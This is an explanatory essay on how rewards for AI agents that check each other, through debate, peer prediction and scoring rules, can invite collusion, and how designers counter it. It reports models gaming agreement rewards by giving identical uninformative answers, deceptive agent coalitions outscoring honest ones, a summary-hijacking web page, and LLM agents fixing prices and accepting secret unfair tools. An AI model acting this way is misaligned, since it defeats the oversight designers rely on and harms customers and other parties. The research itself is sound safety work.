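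Two earlier experiments tested debate on the same reading questions, and it helped judges in only one of them. Its researchers credited longer debates, judges who couldn't see the text at all, and the judges' freedom to ask questions.

When one agent checks another's work, the designer can give them different rewards instead of making both opponents or both colleagues. Suppose one agent writes a program and another reviews it. If the writer loses whatever the reviewer gains, the writer does best by not mentioning lines it is unsure about. If both earn a reward when a judge approves the program, neither has a reason to report a bug that the judge would miss.

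The designer could instead reward the author when the final program works, and give the reviewer +1 for each confirmed bug and −1 for each false alarm. The author then gains by pointing out the doubtful line, and the reviewer expects to gain from reporting a bug only if it is more than 50% sure the bug is real. This requires a reliable way to confirm bugs. Where only a judge's opinion is available, rewarding the agents as opponents is easier to justify, but the designer should give both agents all the documents before the debate.

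## When do rewards make it pay for agents to collude?

Agents can gain by colluding only if their reward can rise while the result the designer wants gets worse. Suppose two agents review programs, half of which contain a fault. Each agent is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They can report honestly or always answer "no fault" without reading the programs.

The table shows what the agents would earn on average under three shared rewards. In the last one, both earn a reward if a judge releases the program. The judge releases it unless a reviewer reports a fault or the judge notices one. The judge notices a fault in 30% of faulty programs.

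| Reward | Both honest | One honest, one always "no fault" | Both always "no fault" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching answers | 0.68 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Average accuracy | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Judge releases the program | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.85 |

Honest reviewers match 68% of the time because both are right on 64% of programs and both are wrong on 4%. If only one stops reading, it earns less reward. If both stop, they match every time, and neither gains by going back to reading alone. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium. A team reward tied to the truth offers no gain from stopping together, but one tied to the judge's approval increases with each step the agents take towards silence.

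When faults are rare, rewarding reviewers for matching each other's answers discourages honesty even if they don't coordinate. If 10% of programs have a fault, a reviewer that finds one can expect the other to agree 38% of the time, so it does better to answer "no fault". Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) note in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that such rewards encourage agents to over-report the majority answer. They support honesty only if, whichever answer an agent sees, the other agent is most likely to have seen the same one.

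### Training on agreement

Some researchers who have no answer key train a model on agreement. The model attempts a question many times, and each attempt earns a reward if it matches the most common answer. No information passes between the attempts, but they all come from the same weights, so training can give them all the same habit.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B, a small model trained this way on science questions. On two questions, one about how to prepare a sugar solution and one about the maximum speed of a wheel, the model worked out the right answer in its reasoning but gave "0" as its final answer. Every attempt gave the same final answer, so every attempt earned the full reward.

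In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the agreement reward rose suddenly just as accuracy on new questions collapsed. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compared training on majority answers with training on correct answers, using the same competition mathematics problems. Agreement rose much faster with majority answers, without a matching gain in accuracy.

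*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that rewarding agreement sometimes improves a model before it collapses. That makes sense if the majority is usually right at first, because answers that match it will then usually be right too. The survey adds that existing safeguards reduce the problem but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers. Checking an answer's content, for example by running its code, can do more. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) points out that such a check can favour a correct answer that few attempts gave.

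### Subtracting empty agreement

Peer prediction also scores agents against each other without an answer key, but it is designed not to reward uninformative agreement. In one version, an agent earns a point if its answer matches another agent's answer to the same question and loses a point if it matches that agent's answer to a different question.

When half of the programs have a fault, honest reviewers match 68% of the time on the same program and 50% of the time on different programs, so each earns the difference, 0.18, on average. Reviewers that always answer "no fault" match every time in both comparisons and earn zero. Honest reviewers still earn more than this when only 10% of programs have a fault, although their reward falls to about 0.065.

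Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, derive a general formula. If both agents answer every question, the average score is

$$2\pi(1-\pi)\,\eta_1\eta_2,$$

where $\pi$ is the share of programs with a fault. The term $\eta_i$ is how much more often reviewer $i$ reports a fault when there is one than when there isn't, which is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 here. An agent that takes a position on only half of the questions earns half as much, so the score also discourages silence.

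The formula assumes that the agents' errors are unrelated, which may not hold for copies of one model. Suppose two copies both report faults in the longest 50% of programs, though length is unrelated to faults. They agree on every program but on only half of the mismatched pairs, so each earns 0.5, nearly three times as much as an honest reviewer. The score rewards agreement whether it comes from shared knowledge or a shared bias, so training on it could strengthen the bias.

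Jiang and colleagues used peer prediction to decide which web pages a language model should summarise. Each question came with seven pages: four that were reliable, one that was correct but thin, one that was deceptive and one that contained instructions meant to hijack the summary. The system scored each page on claims drawn from other pages, so that no page could influence its own test, and discarded low-scoring pages.

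On 1,299 questions from the ClashEval benchmark, 77.1% of the resulting summaries gave the right answer, compared with 38.4% when the system kept the claims that most pages supported and 15.6% when it filtered nothing. In another test, the researchers added four pages that contradicted every claim. A majority-based score rewarded these pages and ranked the hijacking page above the truthful ones, while peer prediction gave the four pages scores near zero.

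These results show that the score can filter sources. They are weaker evidence that the score makes anyone more honest, because the pages were fixed texts and their writers never responded to the reward.

Whether agents are honest also depends on how the designer turns scores into rewards. In most peer prediction methods, honesty maximizes an agent's average score. But an agent rewarded only for passing a cutoff may prefer a strategy with a lower average score and a better chance of an extreme one. Zhang and colleagues examine a remedy that turns each score into a probability of winning a fixed prize. Honesty is then the best strategy under any reward that rises with the score, but the score becomes noisier.

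### Peer prediction with language models

Long written answers rarely match word for word, so they need a different measure of agreement. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a language model, called the expert, to measure how much one agent's answer helps to predict another's. For an answer $A_s$ and another agent's answer $A_t$, the score is

$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t).$$

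If reading $A_s$ raises the expert's probability for $A_t$ from 10% to 20%, $A_s$ earns one bit. If every agent always gives the same answer, the expert can predict it without reading $A_s$, so nobody earns anything.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under this score, and that no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected reward. The proof assumes that all agents and experts share the same beliefs about how answers tend to go together. The researchers call this assumption unrealistic and prove an approximate version for large groups whose beliefs vary but come from the same population.

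To test the score in training, they first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. This recovered most of the lost accuracy without an answer key, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the assessments of a judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

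Peer prediction worked best with a 500-million-parameter expert, and larger experts did worse. The table shows the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was right, for experts or judges of several sizes.

| Parameters | Peer prediction | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues suggest that a capable expert relies less on what the agents write because it can work out the answer itself. That would explain why the score becomes less informative, but not why it starts to favour wrong answers. When the researchers averaged scores and accuracy over whole fields, the correlation between them also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

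The proofs cover only one agent deceiving at a time. In groups of four with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half of the agents were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers mostly still scored higher, though results were mixed when three of the four agents were deceptive. The agents in these tests were prompted to deceive. A group trained on the score might learn to deceive together in ways that score higher.

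### Agents with unknown aims

Peer scores can also influence what agents do. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study agents whose aims and abilities the designer doesn't know. They use the fact that the designer can make a training reward arbitrarily large.

In one scheme, each agent reports its private information and earns a proper score for how well its report predicts the other agents' reports. A second reward cancels any private gain or loss from taking the action the designer wants, and any other action brings an unlimited penalty. If agents with different information have different beliefs about each other, the scheme can make any feasible behaviour an equilibrium.

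In the example, the right answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but both agents prefer to answer 1. When the right answer is 1, both agents hold evidence H. When it is 0, one agent, chosen at random, holds L and the other holds H. The designer has both agents answer 1 only if both report H. The table shows the score an agent earns for its report.

| | Other agent reports H | Other agent reports L |
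|---|---|---|
| Agent reports H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Agent reports L | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent does worse by lying. An agent with H expects 5/9 for honesty and 1/3 for lying, and an agent with L expects 1 for honesty and 7/9 for lying.

If both agents lie by always reporting H, each earns 7/9, more than the average of 2/3 for honesty. This arrangement is unstable, because either could earn 1 by switching to L. But if agent 1 always reports L and agent 2 always reports H, neither gains by changing its report alone. The designer then always chooses 0 and is right only half the time. The scheme therefore has an uninformative equilibrium as well as an honest one.

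It also requires the designer to know what each possible kind of agent wants and believes about the others.

Another scheme bases rewards on the difference between two agents' actions. Bergemann and colleagues warn that penalising disagreement alone may not lead agents to the truth, since they could both choose the same fixed action. Their scheme instead uses the size of the disagreement to infer each agent's bias and correct for it. If agent 1 wants to overshoot the right number by 2 and agent 2 wants to undershoot it by 2, each misses by $2\eta$ in equilibrium, where the designer chooses $\eta$. Setting $\eta$ to 0.05 reduces each error from 2 to 0.1.

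The scheme works only when the biases pull in opposite directions and the designer knows how one relates to the other. Two copies of a model are more likely to share a bias, in which case the difference between their actions would reveal nothing.

### When separately scored agents cooperate

Agents that care about their combined reward can collude to manipulate a separate accuracy reward, even though no agent's reward depends on another's answer. Suppose one expert believes an event has a 40% chance of happening and another believes it has an 80% chance. Each receives the Brier penalty, which is lowest on average for an honest report. The table shows their combined penalty.

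| Reports | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.8 (honest) | 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40 | 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80 |
| Both 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

By both reporting 0.6, they reduce their combined penalty by 0.08 whether or not the event happens. The reduction is the sum of the squared distances between their beliefs and the average, so doubling their disagreement quadruples it. Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, proved that experts who disagree about a yes-or-no event can make a guaranteed gain like this under every strictly proper scoring rule.

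One expert may still need compensation. If the event happens, averaging raises the second expert's penalty from 0.04 to 0.16. People can compensate each other with money, but agents that each learn from their own reward have no obvious way to do so. Agents trained on the sum of their rewards don't need a side payment, because averaging makes that sum higher.

Such averaging can harm the designer even when the average forecast stays the same. *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) points out that the averaging hides disagreement, which may make the designer overconfident, and conceals which expert is more accurate.

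Agents that can talk would earn more on average by exchanging evidence and both reporting the probability it implies than by both reporting 60%. If the event was 50% likely at the start and the two experts' evidence is independent, that probability is 73%. The designer would also get a better forecast. Identical reports therefore don't prove collusion, and the designer needs to see the evidence behind them.

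### Can a scoring rule prevent this?

With two experts, the designer can pay each one their own score minus the other's. The two rewards always add up to zero, so the experts can't gain as a pair, and each still does best by being honest. A zero-sum reward gives the same protection against collusion in a two-agent debate.

Collusion is harder to prevent in a larger group, because some members can gain at the expense of the rest. Suppose a third expert joins and the designer subtracts the group's average score from each expert's own. If the first two again report 0.6, their combined reward rises by about 0.027 and the third expert's falls by the same amount.

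Freeman and colleagues found a rule that prevents guaranteed gains as long as all reports stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. But with five experts and reports between 0.1 and 0.9, its rewards can reach about 10 trillion units. The designer can scale them down, but many experts would then receive almost the same reward whatever they reported.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, removed the restriction on reports. Expert $i$ in a group of $m$ receives

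$$s(p_i) - (m-1)^2\, s(\bar p_{-i}) + \alpha\,\bar p_{-i},$$

where $s$ is the quadratic score, a form of the Brier score in which higher is better. The term $\bar p_{-i}$ is the other experts' average probability for the outcome that occurs, and $\alpha$ is a suitable constant. The first two terms make any coalition's total reward depend only on the average of its reports. The third ensures that changing this average lowers the total for at least one outcome.

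This rule could be very noisy as a training reward. With ten agents, it multiplies the score of the others' average by 81, so an agent's reward would depend mostly on what its teammates did. It also rules out only guaranteed gains, so a coalition may still find a joint misreport from which every member expects to gain on average.

Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, tried to remove those gains too, by pairing experts at random after they report and subtracting the partner's score from each expert's own. However, the proof considers each expert's reward separately, so it doesn't cover experts who pool their rewards. If two of four experts pool theirs, they are paired with each other a third of the time. The rest of the time, they still gain 0.08 by both reporting 0.6, so their average gain is about 0.053.

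For AI agents, it may be simpler to collect each agent's report before it sees the others and to train each agent only on its own score. This doesn't help when copies of one model have already learnt the same habit, as in the training runs that ended with the agents giving the same answer to every question.

### Do language-model agents collude?

Anthropic found that individually rewarded agents colluded in a pricing game. Three to eight agents sold a product that they all bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. Without direct communication, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list.

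An agent that cares only about its own profit can still gain from high prices. Suppose $n$ sellers split the market equally at a high price. A seller that slightly undercuts the others takes almost the whole market for one round, but a price war then removes everyone's profit. Keeping the price high earns each seller $1/n$ of the market's profit per round, which is more than undercutting earns if more than $n$ rounds remain. Paying the sellers as a team would make high prices even more attractive. Customers lose under both individual and team rewards, because neither includes customers' interests.

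The result without a private channel is harder to interpret. Sellers with identical costs would also charge matching prices under full competition, so the evidence for collusion depends on how far prices stayed above the wholesale price. Copies of one model may also match prices because they reason alike. That similarity can also hurt them. In another of Anthropic's games, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all stopped cooperating at the same time and lowered their own rewards.

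Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether agents would choose to collude. Four agents played either a competitive bluffing game or a game with a shared resource that needed upkeep. The researchers offered an agent a secret tool, either a private channel or strategic hints, to share with one partner. The offer stated that the tool was unfair to the other players, and there was no penalty for refusing.

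Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. Accepting didn't always create an alliance, because the chosen partner also had to agree. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer but mostly chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner for the hints, so only 3% of those offers led to an alliance.

The stated goal affected some models' choices. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise points and survival, acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14% for GPT-4.1 and to 24% for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4.1 still accepted the private channel every time, and the eight models with downloadable weights didn't change their choices. The scoring rules remained in the prompt, so these agents still had a reason to seek an advantage.

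Refusals also depended on wording. When a neutral description left out the unfairness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also refused two fair tools that were open to every player, so its original refusals weren't specific to collusion.

In matches between smaller models, allied agents coordinated against the others and earned persistently higher scores. Some of this coordination came from following instructions, since the hints in the bluffing game told partners not to challenge each other. The results still show that relative rewards can leave room for collusion when more than two agents compete. Two debaters in a zero-sum game have nobody else to take rewards from, but two of four competing agents can gain at the expense of the others.
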